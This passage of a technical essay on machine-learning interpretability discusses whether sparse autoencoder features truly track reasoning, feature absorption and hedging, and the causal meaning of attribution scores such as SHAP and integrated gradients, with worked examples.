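and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Here u = 2.5, which gives a limit of 1.4%. The exact figure for this case is smaller still, at 0.24%, and it depends heavily on how many directions share the variation.

| Directions sharing the variation | Energy kept by the cue | Energy kept by the variation |
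|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 42% |
| 25 | 56% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 56% | 0.24% |

The Lasso kept X₃ for a similar reason, since one coefficient on X₃ incurred a smaller penalty than two on the causes. TopK has a weaker form of the same bias. With five active entries, one captures all of the cue's energy, while the other four capture roughly a quarter of the variation's energy. Those four directions also change from input to input, so none of them would stand out as a feature for reasoning.

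Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and a trained SAE differs from the theorem's setting. It has many more features than dimensions, its directions overlap, and its encoder computes the activations in one pass instead of solving a minimization for each input. The extra features matter most because real variation is unlikely to be spread evenly. If proofs by cases are common in the training text, for example, the SAE can reduce its error by learning a feature for them. But the theorem also assumes a perfect dictionary, and a trained one may be worse.

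The theorem also assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If a network had one direction that was active whenever it reasoned, that direction would behave like v₁ in the algebra, and sparse coding would keep it. The theorem shows that sparsity favours things that stay constant over things that vary, but whether the constant part is the word "wait" or the reasoning itself is an empirical question.

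### Testing candidate reasoning features

Ma and colleagues tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer, reasoning dataset and feature-ranking method. They used six open-weight models from the Gemma and Llama families, including one that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning. Their reasoning text was either worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or answers to general questions with the reasoning written out, and their other text came from ordinary web pages. They cut every text to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in it.

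In most configurations they ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between a feature's average activations on the two kinds of text divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. These features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main configurations, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well. But a worked solution differs from a web page in vocabulary, subject and layout as well as in reasoning.

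The first test was token injection. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning text and inserted three of them into web text. They also tried inserting short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually came before them. They classified each feature by its largest increase in activation from any of these methods. An increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations made a feature "token-driven", and an increase from 0.2 up to 0.8 put it in a weaker category.

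In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of these categories, and between 23% and 66% fell into the strongest. The two Gemma 2 models were less sensitive: 43% to 56% of their candidates fell into any category, mostly the weakest. The baseline was the same web text without insertions, so inserting any words at all might have caused part of each increase. Still, inserting a few words often had a large effect. In one configuration with Gemma 3 12B, injection raised the candidates' average activation by about a third, to the level found on real reasoning text.

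The second test used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples to the remaining candidates. Gemini received the texts and tokens that activated a feature most, generated a hypothesis about what the feature detected, and wrote non-reasoning text that fitted it. This text counted as a counterexample if it reached at least half the feature's highest activation on reasoning text. Gemini also paraphrased the reasoning that had activated the feature most, keeping its meaning, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that highest value. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early after finding three counterexamples of each kind.

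None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations qualified as a reasoning feature, and neither did any of the 117 from three other models. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". The paraphrases are stronger evidence than the count of zero, because a feature that barely activates when the same argument is reworded can't be tracking the argument. The count is weaker evidence because few features of any kind would survive ten rounds of a capable model searching for counterexamples. A fair comparison would put features for simple concepts, such as dogs, through the same search.

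Finally, they steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidates, adding each feature's direction at twice its highest activation. They measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Feature amplified | Accuracy on AIME | Accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
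| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues' abstract describes these changes as minimal, which fits feature 578 but not the other two. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A score of 13.6% suggests that the push stopped the model from giving usable answers. The features affected the output, but without a comparison to a push of the same size in a random direction, it is hard to tell whether these particular directions mattered.

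### Could the cue be part of the mechanism?

Ma and colleagues cite more encouraging studies from 2025 by Constantin Venhoff, Xi Chen, Zihao Li and their colleagues, who chose features by the same kind of contrast and found that steering them made the model reason for longer or with more confidence. The token injection results don't contradict these findings, because a feature can respond to "wait" and still lengthen the reasoning when amplified.

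In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), suppressing features also changed how a model reasoned. Cheng and colleagues suppressed the three features with the highest total activation in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model while it wrote out its reasoning. Each time, the formatting of formulas and final answers got worse, and suppressing one of the features made the output longer and more repetitive. They concluded that reasoning and formatting are closely coupled in the model, but selecting features by total activation could equally well pick out features that only handle formatting.

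Defenders of reasoning features can also reply that the cue word may itself affect the reasoning. Once a language model has written "wait", that word is part of the input for everything it writes next. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that many "wait" tokens appear near a jump in the probability of the answer. Those before the jump tend to introduce a reconsideration, and those after it a check. This evidence shows only an association, since the model may write "wait" because it has already begun to change course.

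Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be a real part of how a model reasons. They cite research by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in which simple wording changes during a model's reasoning considerably improved its scores. They take this as a reason not to treat steering as evidence that a feature represents reasoning. But if inserting a word improves the answers, that word is a cause of the improvement.

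The same feature can therefore be both a proxy for reasoning and a cause of it. Suppose a feature detects "wait" and also makes the model more likely to write it. The feature is only a proxy when the model reads someone else's text, because adding "wait" to a recipe activates it without adding an argument. But it can cause reasoning when the model is writing, by making the model write "wait", which then leads it to reason. Steering results support this causal claim, but they don't justify labelling the feature "reasoning" and using it to detect reasoning in new text.

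Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by activation. A model may represent its reasoning across many features, or in features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning.

### Feature absorption

Correlated concepts can also distort each other's features. Absorption happens when one concept includes another, as "starts with S" includes the word "short". *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses this example to explain why a feature for the general concept may be inactive even when the concept is plainly present.

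A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can lower its L1 penalty by combining features that occur together. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for everything else about "short", where p and q are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation on "short" is p + q. A dictionary with separate features for p and q needs two active entries, giving an L1 penalty of 2λ, where λ is the penalty coefficient. A dictionary with a "short" feature along p + q reconstructs the activation just as exactly with one active entry and a penalty of about 1.41λ. The SAE therefore tends to learn the combined direction and leave its "starts with S" feature inactive on that word.

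The general feature doesn't activate on "short" because a more specific feature covers that word, much as the age coefficient excluded the effects that passed through smoking. A researcher who sees the general feature activate on "snake" and "stone" will probably label it "starts with S", and might then wrongly conclude from its inactivity on "short" that the model doesn't represent that word's first letter. Removing the "short" feature would also remove the information about the first letter, so a researcher who ablates it could attribute an effect of the general concept to a rare word.

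Researchers usually measure absorption with first letters because every word's first letter is known. As *Tree SAE* (2026) describes, they train a linear probe to find the direction for a letter, use a sparse probe to find the SAE features that detect it, and count the words those features miss. If other features make up for the miss in three out of ten words, the absorption rate is 30%. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* reports higher rates when the SAE has fewer active features, as expected from the sparsity argument.

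*C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty to reduce absorption, measured the absorption rate for all 26 letters in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had rates below 10%. Common letters tended to have somewhat higher rates, but the evidence was weak. The rank correlation was 0.40 (p = 0.041), and the ordinary correlation was not significant.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a case in which the general direction replaces the specific ones. Suppose k related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together. Each consists of a shared "fruit" part and a part of its own with size α. Coding them separately takes k entries. Coding only the shared part takes one, but leaves an error of α²k. If each entry costs λ, the single entry is cheaper when

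λ > α²k/(k − 1).

For three fruits with α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. In all 30 of Zhang and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value. The result resembles Ma and colleagues' theorem in that a large penalty on activity preserves only what the cases share.

### Feature hedging

The reconstruction error can distort features too, even without a sparsity penalty. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few features to represent every concept in the data mixes correlated concepts. This could produce the direction in the pneumonia classifier that combined A's letterhead with signs of old age.

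Suppose 30% of notes carry the letterhead alone, 10% carry it together with signs of old age, and the rest have neither. Each concept adds a direction of length 1 to the activations, the two directions are perpendicular, and the SAE has only one feature to represent both. If the feature points along the letterhead direction, it leaves out the old-age part in 10% of notes, and the average squared error is 0.100. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction, the best choice is 0.96 times the letterhead direction plus 0.29 times the old-age direction, which lowers the error to 0.070. A stronger L1 penalty does little to discourage this mixture, because the mixed feature is active on exactly the same notes as the pure one.

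Chanin and colleagues found SAE features that mixed correlated concepts in simulations. When two concepts tended to exclude each other, the feature for one contained a negative amount of the other. When two concepts were only moderately correlated and neither included the other, a strong L1 penalty could prevent the mixing. An SAE with enough features for both such concepts also learned them correctly.

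Hedging in language models can be measured by adding 64 features to a trained SAE and continuing to train it, alongside a copy without the additions. If the old features had been hedging, their directions should shift as the new features take over what had been mixed into them. The measure is how much of this shift lies along the new features' directions, minus how much would lie along random ones. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater at widths of 4,096 features and below, but it was still above zero at 65,536.

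In one real dictionary, a newly added feature was active on links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most along the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that such links use. The two often occur together, and before the new feature was added, the "rel" feature had contained part of the style sheet concept.

Making the dictionary wider reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption, because a wider dictionary has more specific features that can fire in place of the general ones, and no single width avoids both problems. *SynthSAEBench* includes both correlated and nested concepts in its synthetic data so that researchers can vary each separately.

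### Grammatical features without causal effects

A feature can match a concept very well and still have no effect on the output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on three artificial languages with known rules: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English-like sentences. Each network produced valid sequences more than 99% of the time. Menon and colleagues then trained SAEs on the activations halfway through the networks.

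The TopK dictionaries had features that closely matched the grammar. In the arithmetic language, one was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. In the English-like language, another was active only on adjectives. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty had no such interpretable features. Results also varied widely with details such as how the researchers normalized the data.

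To test the arithmetic feature, they gave the network unfinished sequences and held the feature at zero, at its highest observed value, or at the negative of that value. If the network used the feature as a signal to write one more expression, these changes should have affected how many it wrote. Four of the test sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the network wrote exactly that many in every condition. Forcing the adjective feature up or down likewise barely changed the parts of speech in the output.

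These results show that neither feature controls the output by itself. The network could still use the count by reading it from the features that Menon and colleagues didn't change.

Their remedy was an extra term in the training objective. Let l₁ and l₂ be the lists of feature activations for two tokens in the same sequence, and let g stand for the decoder together with the rest of the network, so that g(l₁) is the output for the first token. For a random mixing weight w between 0 and 1, the extra term is the squared difference between

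g(w·l₁ + (1 − w)·l₂) and w·g(l₁) + (1 − w)·g(l₂).

A mixture of two tokens' features should give the same mixture of their outputs. After this training, raising the adjective feature made nouns more likely to come next, as the grammar requires. But the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply once the output changed noticeably.

The method found features with predictable effects only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and none in the other two languages. Menon and colleagues explain that the extra term rewards features whose effects are close to linear. An adjective always has the same possible successors, so the network can handle it fairly directly. A noun's possible successors depend on whether it is a subject or an object, which takes more complicated computation to work out. The term also doesn't reward large effects, because a feature that does nothing satisfies the equation perfectly.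 Adding the term makes effects more predictable, but the method can miss the features that control the most interesting behaviour.

### Changing what the dictionary learns

TopK removes the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, but it limits how many features can be active at once, so training still favours combining concepts in one feature. TopK features can also match a concept's direction without ever becoming active on that concept, as Bal found in synthetic data.

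Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka SAEs, are designed to reduce absorption. The first 128 features, for example, must reconstruct the activations by themselves, as must the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. If a general feature switched off on specific cases, the smaller sets would reconstruct those cases poorly, so training favours keeping it on. But each small set is a narrow dictionary, which makes it more prone to hedging.

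Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. In a simulation, they made the two errors nearly cancel by giving the smaller sets less weight in training. In Gemma 2 2B, a nested dictionary with each set weighted at about 0.75 times the next larger one did better on several benchmarks than either an ordinary dictionary or a standard nested one. They don't expect one weight to suit every pair of concepts.

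In another approach, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE to reconstruct activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. If "wait" affects one token in a 64-token passage, it adds only 1/64 of its strength to the average, while something present throughout the passage keeps its full strength.

Wang and colleagues then searched each dictionary for a feature that detected backtracking, where the writer abandons a plan and tries another. They tested these features on passages that kept the change of plan but not words such as "wait". The feature from averaged activations detected 66% of the passages, and the features from two token-level dictionaries detected fewer than 5%. This test is milder than Ma and colleagues' search for counterexamples and covers only one kind of reasoning, but it suggests that some of the dependence on cue words comes from training on single tokens and not from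 sparsity alone.

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) uses one set of features per reasoning step. A classifier trained on those features predicted each step's correctness at least 10% more accurately than always guessing the more common answer. The features therefore contain information about correctness, but the model may not use it.

Wang and colleagues also trained a dictionary to predict the neighbouring passage of the same document instead of reconstructing its own input. It was the best of their dictionaries at matching passages from the same document that shared few words, with the right passage among its top five choices 77.0% of the time. This objective could make a dictionary more likely to learn some proxies for causes in the data. For example, a hospital's writing style runs through a whole patient note, so it would help predict the next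 passage even if it had nothing to do with the illness.

All of these methods still leave out the network's later layers. End-to-end training, which Dan Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024, includes them by basing the training loss on the difference between the network's normal output and its output when x̂ replaces x. In the earlier example, a feature for the date format would no longer help reduce the loss, because the later layers don't use it, but a feature for the weak signal that decides the output would.

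This brings the objective much closer to the question about the model, but it doesn't remove the effects of correlation. If A's letterhead and signs of old age both raise the predicted probability of pneumonia and nearly always occur together in the training notes, one mixed feature can reproduce the output almost as well as two separate features. The sparsity constraint then favours the mixed feature. Separating the letterhead from the signs of old age requires notes in which one appears without the other, or an intervention that changes only one.

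## Do attribution scores show what causes the outcome or what the model uses?

Attribution scores usually concern a model's inputs, such as a patient's age or a word in a note, whose meaning is plain, while the meaning of a dictionary feature is often unclear. But a score for age could describe either how ageing affects the patient or how the number in the age column affects the model's output, and the two are easy to confuse. Researchers also score internal components, which raises further problems.

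### Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

The simplest attribution score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes when input xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay the same. In a linear model, it equals the coefficient of xᵢ. The gradient can be 0 even when an input affects the output. Suppose a model's output equals its only input, x, up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

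Integrated gradients avoids this by comparing the input with a baseline x′, such as an all-black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line)

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

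Shapley values are complete too, with the average output in place of f(x′). For two inputs, the score of the first is

score₁ = ½[v(x₁) − v(none)] + ½[v(x₁, x₂) − v(x₂)],

where v is the expected output when the software knows only the listed inputs. A model can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other cases and averages the outputs. Marginal Shapley values draw the missing inputs from all cases, which breaks their correlation with the known ones. Conditional Shapley values draw them only from cases that match the known inputs, which keeps the correlation. (Many papers call the two versions interventional and observational.)

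### Two small models that separate the versions

In the heartbeat example from the discussion of probes, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is the heartbeat. The two are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. When s = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and the output is 1.

| Inputs the software knows | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
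|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| x₂ = 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional column has 1.5 because a reading of 3 is on average half signal and half heartbeat, and 0 in the next row because the heartbeat alone gives no information about the signal. Putting the columns into the formula gives marginal scores of +3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, and conditional scores of +1.25 and −0.25. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also gives +3 and −2. So all three methods give a nonzero score to x₂, which is unrelated to s.

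Now let the model be f = x₁, with a second input, x₂, that it ignores. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and both equal 1 in this case. The marginal scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional scores are 0.55 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂, even though the model ignores x₂. Knowing x₂ alone raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9, and knowing it after x₁ adds nothing, so its score is ½ × 0.9 = 0.45.

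### The causal argument for marginal scores

When Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined its scores with conditional averages but approximated these with marginal averages, because marginal averages are easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the scores should be defined with marginal averages instead. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

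Their argument separates the features of a real object from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. In the world, age may affect blood pressure, or a third factor may affect both. Inside the computer, the numbers for age and blood pressure are simply two causes of the output. Setting one number by intervention leaves the other as it was, so the other keeps its usual distribution. In symbols,

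E[f | do(x₁ = 3)] = E[f(3, X₂)],

which is exactly the marginal average. The only causal knowledge needed is that the inputs cause the output.

Marginal scores fill in missing inputs without regard to the known ones, which can create impossible cases, such as a ten-year-old who has smoked for forty years. These cases are absent from the training data, so the model's output on them may be meaningless, but it still counts towards the score.

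Chen and colleagues, who think the choice between the two versions should depend on the purpose, tested both on a linear model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set them to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. That result was guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is the change in the output (here the log odds of default) from setting that feature to its average. The test confirms what the score means, but it doesn't show whether changing the feature would make anyone more likely to repay.

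Chen and colleagues illustrate conditional scores with a model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it still got credit when they included it in the explanation. They suggest that such scores could reveal a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive characteristic that its builders left out, though they note that a plain correlation analysis could also find inputs that stand in for it. The choice between the two versions is still controversial, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

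### Should a suppressor get credit?

Neither version gives the heartbeat channel a score of zero, and some researchers think a good method should. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) tentatively proposed that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They then calculated the scores that common methods give a suppressor. Gradients failed this definition, as did permutation importance, which shuffles one input among the cases and measures the loss of accuracy. In the heartbeat example, shuffling x₂ raises the average squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling x₁ raises it to 4.

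*Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes how people can misread attribution scores in practice. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may reject the model for relying on something irrelevant. An auditor who sees a high score for a protected characteristic such as sex may conclude that the model discriminates, when it is only removing variation related to sex from another input. Tests that delete high-scoring inputs and check whether accuracy falls would not expose these mistakes, because deleting a suppressor, such as age in the first example, does reduce accuracy.

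The marginal score can be defended on the grounds that x₂ does change this model's output. If the heartbeat sensor fails and reads 0, the output rises from 1 to 3, so the score of −2 correctly describes the sensor's contribution. On this view, the score is right about the model and is wrong only if someone reads it as a claim about the data. Janzing and colleagues' argument supports this view.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues question whether the model "uses" x₂. The model's output equals s, so across real cases it is unrelated to x₂. If the patient's heartbeat rises by 1, both channels rise by 1 and the output stays the same. Changing x₂ affects the output only when the change is artificial and leaves the other channel fixed, and they doubt that the response to such unnatural inputs helps anyone understand the model.

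The disagreement is therefore about which intervention matters. An engineer worried about a broken sensor needs to know the effect of changing one input value, which marginal scores measure. A doctor who wonders whether a faster heartbeat would alter the diagnosis needs to know the effect of a change in the patient. The conditional score of −0.25, which arises because x₁ is a collider, is harder to defend because it matches neither the effect of changing the input value (−2) nor the association with the signal (0).

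The definition based on association can miss real causes. Suppose two switches control a staircase light, and flipping either one always turns the light on or off. If each switch is up half the time at random, the light is on half the time whichever way one switch is set. Neither switch is associated with the light on its own, so the definition would call both unimportant. But Haufe, Wilming and colleagues' main demand doesn't depend on this definition. They want researchers to state the problem formally, then design a method for it and test the method on data where the right answer is known. That would help whether researchers are asking what causes the outcome or what the model uses.

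*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents a method that follows this programme without needing a causal diagram. The method starts from a local linear approximation of the model, such as the one LIME fits to the model's outputs on altered copies of an input. It then converts the approximation's weights into a pattern, much as the earlier conversion did for probes, but uses only training cases near that input. In a small nonlinear example with a pure distractor, LIME, gradients and a version of SHAP all gave the distractor substantial scores, while the new method gave it almost none. The resulting scores still reflect only association, as any pattern does.

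### When the score and the effect have opposite signs

SHAP's documentation includes a warning against causal readings. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription service and train a model to predict who will renew. The three inputs with the highest importance scores are the discount offered, spending on advertising, and the number of bugs the customer reported. Because the data are simulated, the researchers can compare the scores with the true effects.

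| Input | Higher values move the prediction | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Down | Small increase |
| Bugs reported | Up | None (encountering bugs lowers renewal) |
| Advertising | Up | None |
| Regional economy | Up | Increase |

The discount gets the wrong sign because of an unmeasured variable, how much the customer needs the product. Salespeople offer bigger discounts to customers who need it less, and those customers often leave anyway. Customers who need the product more also report more bugs and renew more often. A company that acted on the scores would cut its discounts and, in Dillon and colleagues' example, ask its engineers to introduce bugs.

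Advertising's confounders are all in the data, so its problem is different. The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product a lot or have just had an upgrade, and both raise renewal. Advertising summarizes them in one number, so regularization favors it, as it favored X₃ in the Lasso. The model gets the direction of the economy's effect right because the economy is unrelated to every other variable, measured or not.

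Dillon and colleagues correct the advertising estimate with double machine learning. They use the same confounders to predict advertising with one model and renewal with another. They then test whether the unexplained part of advertising predicts the unexplained part of renewal, and find no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The same procedure can't correct the discount estimate unless someone measures how much each customer needs the product, just as no choice of regression could remove the effect of U in the stroke example.

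In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), including Maarten van Smeden, one of the critics in the OpenSAFELY dispute, explicitly connect attribution scores with the Table 2 fallacy. They simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained a well-calibrated model to predict kidney disease. Smoking, a true cause, had the lowest SHAP importance because it acted through a mediator, high blood pressure, that was also an input. An insulin prescription had the highest importance, although insulin had no effect, because diabetes, a confounder, was not recorded. Age raised the risk in the simulation but lowered the prediction. This was collider bias, because both age and kidney disease make hospital admission more likely and the data included only hospital patients. All three problems appeared in one chart, and the model's accuracy did not reveal them.

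### Evidence that researchers misread the scores

Despite the warnings, researchers still draw such conclusions. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, searched more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used one of them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data, typically that a variable has a positive impact on the outcome or that one variable matters more than another. One paper recommended machine learning with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS" (ordinary least-squares regression).

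Ragodos and colleagues then tested whether the scores recover the true coefficients of a simulated linear equation, a weaker requirement than identifying causes. The scores often had the wrong sign or order, even when the inputs were independent and the model was accurate. This happens partly because a marginal score compares an input with its average, so an input with a positive coefficient gets a negative score for anyone who has less of it than average. Dividing each score by the input's distance from its average improved the match with the coefficients, but Ragodos and colleagues still advise using the scores only to suggest hypotheses.

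Ranking inputs by average absolute score doesn't show whether each input raises or lowers the model's output. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a SHAP-based regression table to show this direction, and proves that an input can be important without having an overall direction. If the output depends on the square of an input that is symmetric around zero, the input can rank first in importance and have a coefficient of exactly zero. The table therefore also reports how well the regression reproduces the model and how stable its coefficients are. The paper warns against reading the table causally.

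### Impossibility results

So far the defence of marginal scores has been that they are at least right about the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show how little a score may reveal even there. With a single input, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(x′), whatever the method. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, and compare three models:

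| Model | Score | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|
| Equals x up to 1, then stays at 1 | 1 | None |
| x/2 | 1 | Increase |
| Distance between x and 1 | 0 | Increase |

An input can have a score of 1 and no local effect, or a score of 0 and a local effect. The theorem extends this to many inputs. It covers every method that is complete and linear, where linear means that if a model is a sum of one-input functions, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. If the possible models are flexible enough, as neural networks are, no test based on such a score is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near a given case. The gradient does show how the model responds to very small changes, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

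The theorem covers the worst case, so attribution methods might work better on networks trained on real data. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attribution scores could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing. Gradients and other local methods did better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding which change is of interest, making that change to the input many times, and recording the outputs.

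Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, on how inputs can be ranked. Suppose two inputs are nearly interchangeable, and retraining with a different random seed produces one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking must put a different input first for each model, a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking (unrelated to the completeness above) must have no ties. No ranking can meet all three requirements. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

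Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets that Caraker and colleagues surveyed. They also derive that in an idealized form of gradient boosting, the method behind many models of tabular data, the favoured one of two equally useful inputs gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is more than five times the credit. Averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models brought ranking reversals below 1%, but it meant reporting some inputs as tied. The average also describes the training procedure rather than the one model that a bank or hospital has deployed. If one of the tied inputs is a cause and the other its near-copy, reporting a tie is more honest than reporting a confident ranking, but someone still has to find out which input is the cause.

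### Scores that use a causal diagram

Several methods add causal knowledge to Shapley values. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) accept Janzing and colleagues' use of intervention but apply it to the real-world features, so setting one input also changes the inputs it affects. For example, a model might predict bicycle rentals from temperature alone. For two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter, the marginal scores are identical. Causal Shapley values attribute part of the prediction to the season, because season affects temperature. The method also splits each score into a direct and an indirect part.

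In the earlier case where the model is f = x₁ and doesn't use x₂, the causal score of x₂ is 0.45 if x₂ causes x₁, and 0 if x₁ causes x₂ or a third variable causes both. The user therefore has to supply a causal diagram of the inputs, but it doesn't need to include the outcome. The diagram can be partial, as long as it puts groups of inputs in causal order and shows whether the correlations within a group come from a common cause or from mutual influence.

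These scores still explain the model's output. In the subscription example, the discount's causal Shapley value would have the same wrong sign as before, because the prediction falls as the discount rises and the discount affects no other input. Suppressors also keep their scores. If x₂ in the heartbeat example is the heartbeat itself and so causes part of x₁, the scores are +2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

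*Causal SHAP*, by Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), learns a causal diagram from the data instead of requiring the user to supply one. It uses the PC algorithm, which connects every pair of variables, removes a connection when the two are independent given some of the others, and then works out the direction of as many of the remaining connections as it can. Several diagrams usually fit the data equally well, so the method averages the effects they imply. It then multiplies each input's score by that input's share of the total effect on the real outcome, and rescales the results so they add up to the model's output.

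The PC algorithm assumes that no common causes are missing, and that assumption would fail in the subscription example. Mixing the two questions can also hide faults in the model, because an input with no causal path to the outcome gets a score of zero even if the model relies on it heavily. With a correct diagram for the pneumonia classifier, the letterhead would get a score of zero, which would hide the model's reliance on it from an auditor who should find it.

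Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, drop the model's output from the formula and explain the real outcome. In their example, a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose depends on both:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

Conventional Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative relevance, which wrongly suggests that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. This happens because glucose is a collider. Both diabetes and a large breakfast raise it, so a large breakfast can explain a high reading without the disease. The new method treats the input it is scoring as an observation but sets the other inputs by intervention. This cuts the arrows into glucose and removes the false association, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. In the heartbeat example, the scores are +1.25 and 0, which no longer add up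 to the output of 1.

This method needs the most knowledge because it requires a full causal diagram that includes the outcome and all common causes. It also needs a way to estimate the interventions' effects. Martin and Haufe tested it mainly on simulated data and on a set of eight proteins whose causal relations are known. The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs.

| Method | What it explains | Causal diagram needed | Score of the heartbeat channel |
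|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | Model's output | None | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley | Model's output, given the data's correlations | None | −0.25 |
| Causal Shapley | Model's output, after effects among the inputs | Inputs only, possibly partial | −1 |
| Causal SHAP | A mixture of output and outcome | Inputs and outcome, learned from data | Undefined, since neither input causes s |
| cc-Shapley | Real outcome | Inputs and outcome, complete | 0 |

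Even a cc-Shapley value is not a causal effect. In this example, glucose gets a high score although it is a result of diabetes, and lowering it would not cure the patient. Martin and Haufe intend this, because they want to credit any variable that carries information about the outcome. Proxies therefore get credit too. In the subscription example, advertising would still get a positive score, even with the right diagram and every variable measured, because on its own it is associated with renewal.

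To remove proxies as well, the method would have to intervene on the scored input too. Yonghan Jung and colleagues proposed a score that does this, do-Shapley, in 2022. Martin and Haufe object that it gives every input in the diabetes example a score of zero, but zero is the right score for both breakfast and blood glucose if the question is what causes diabetes.

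## Can scores from different layers be compared with one another?

Researchers also compute attribution scores for a network's internal parts, and often rank parts from every layer in a single list. Features in earlier layers help determine those in later layers, so such a ranking can repeat the original Table 2 fallacy by comparing one feature's total effect with another's direct effect.

### Two features and two rankings

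Suppose feature A is in an early layer and feature B is in the last layer. On some input, both have an activation of 1, and A supplies 0.8 of B's activation. The output is 0.2A + 0.5B, or 0.7.

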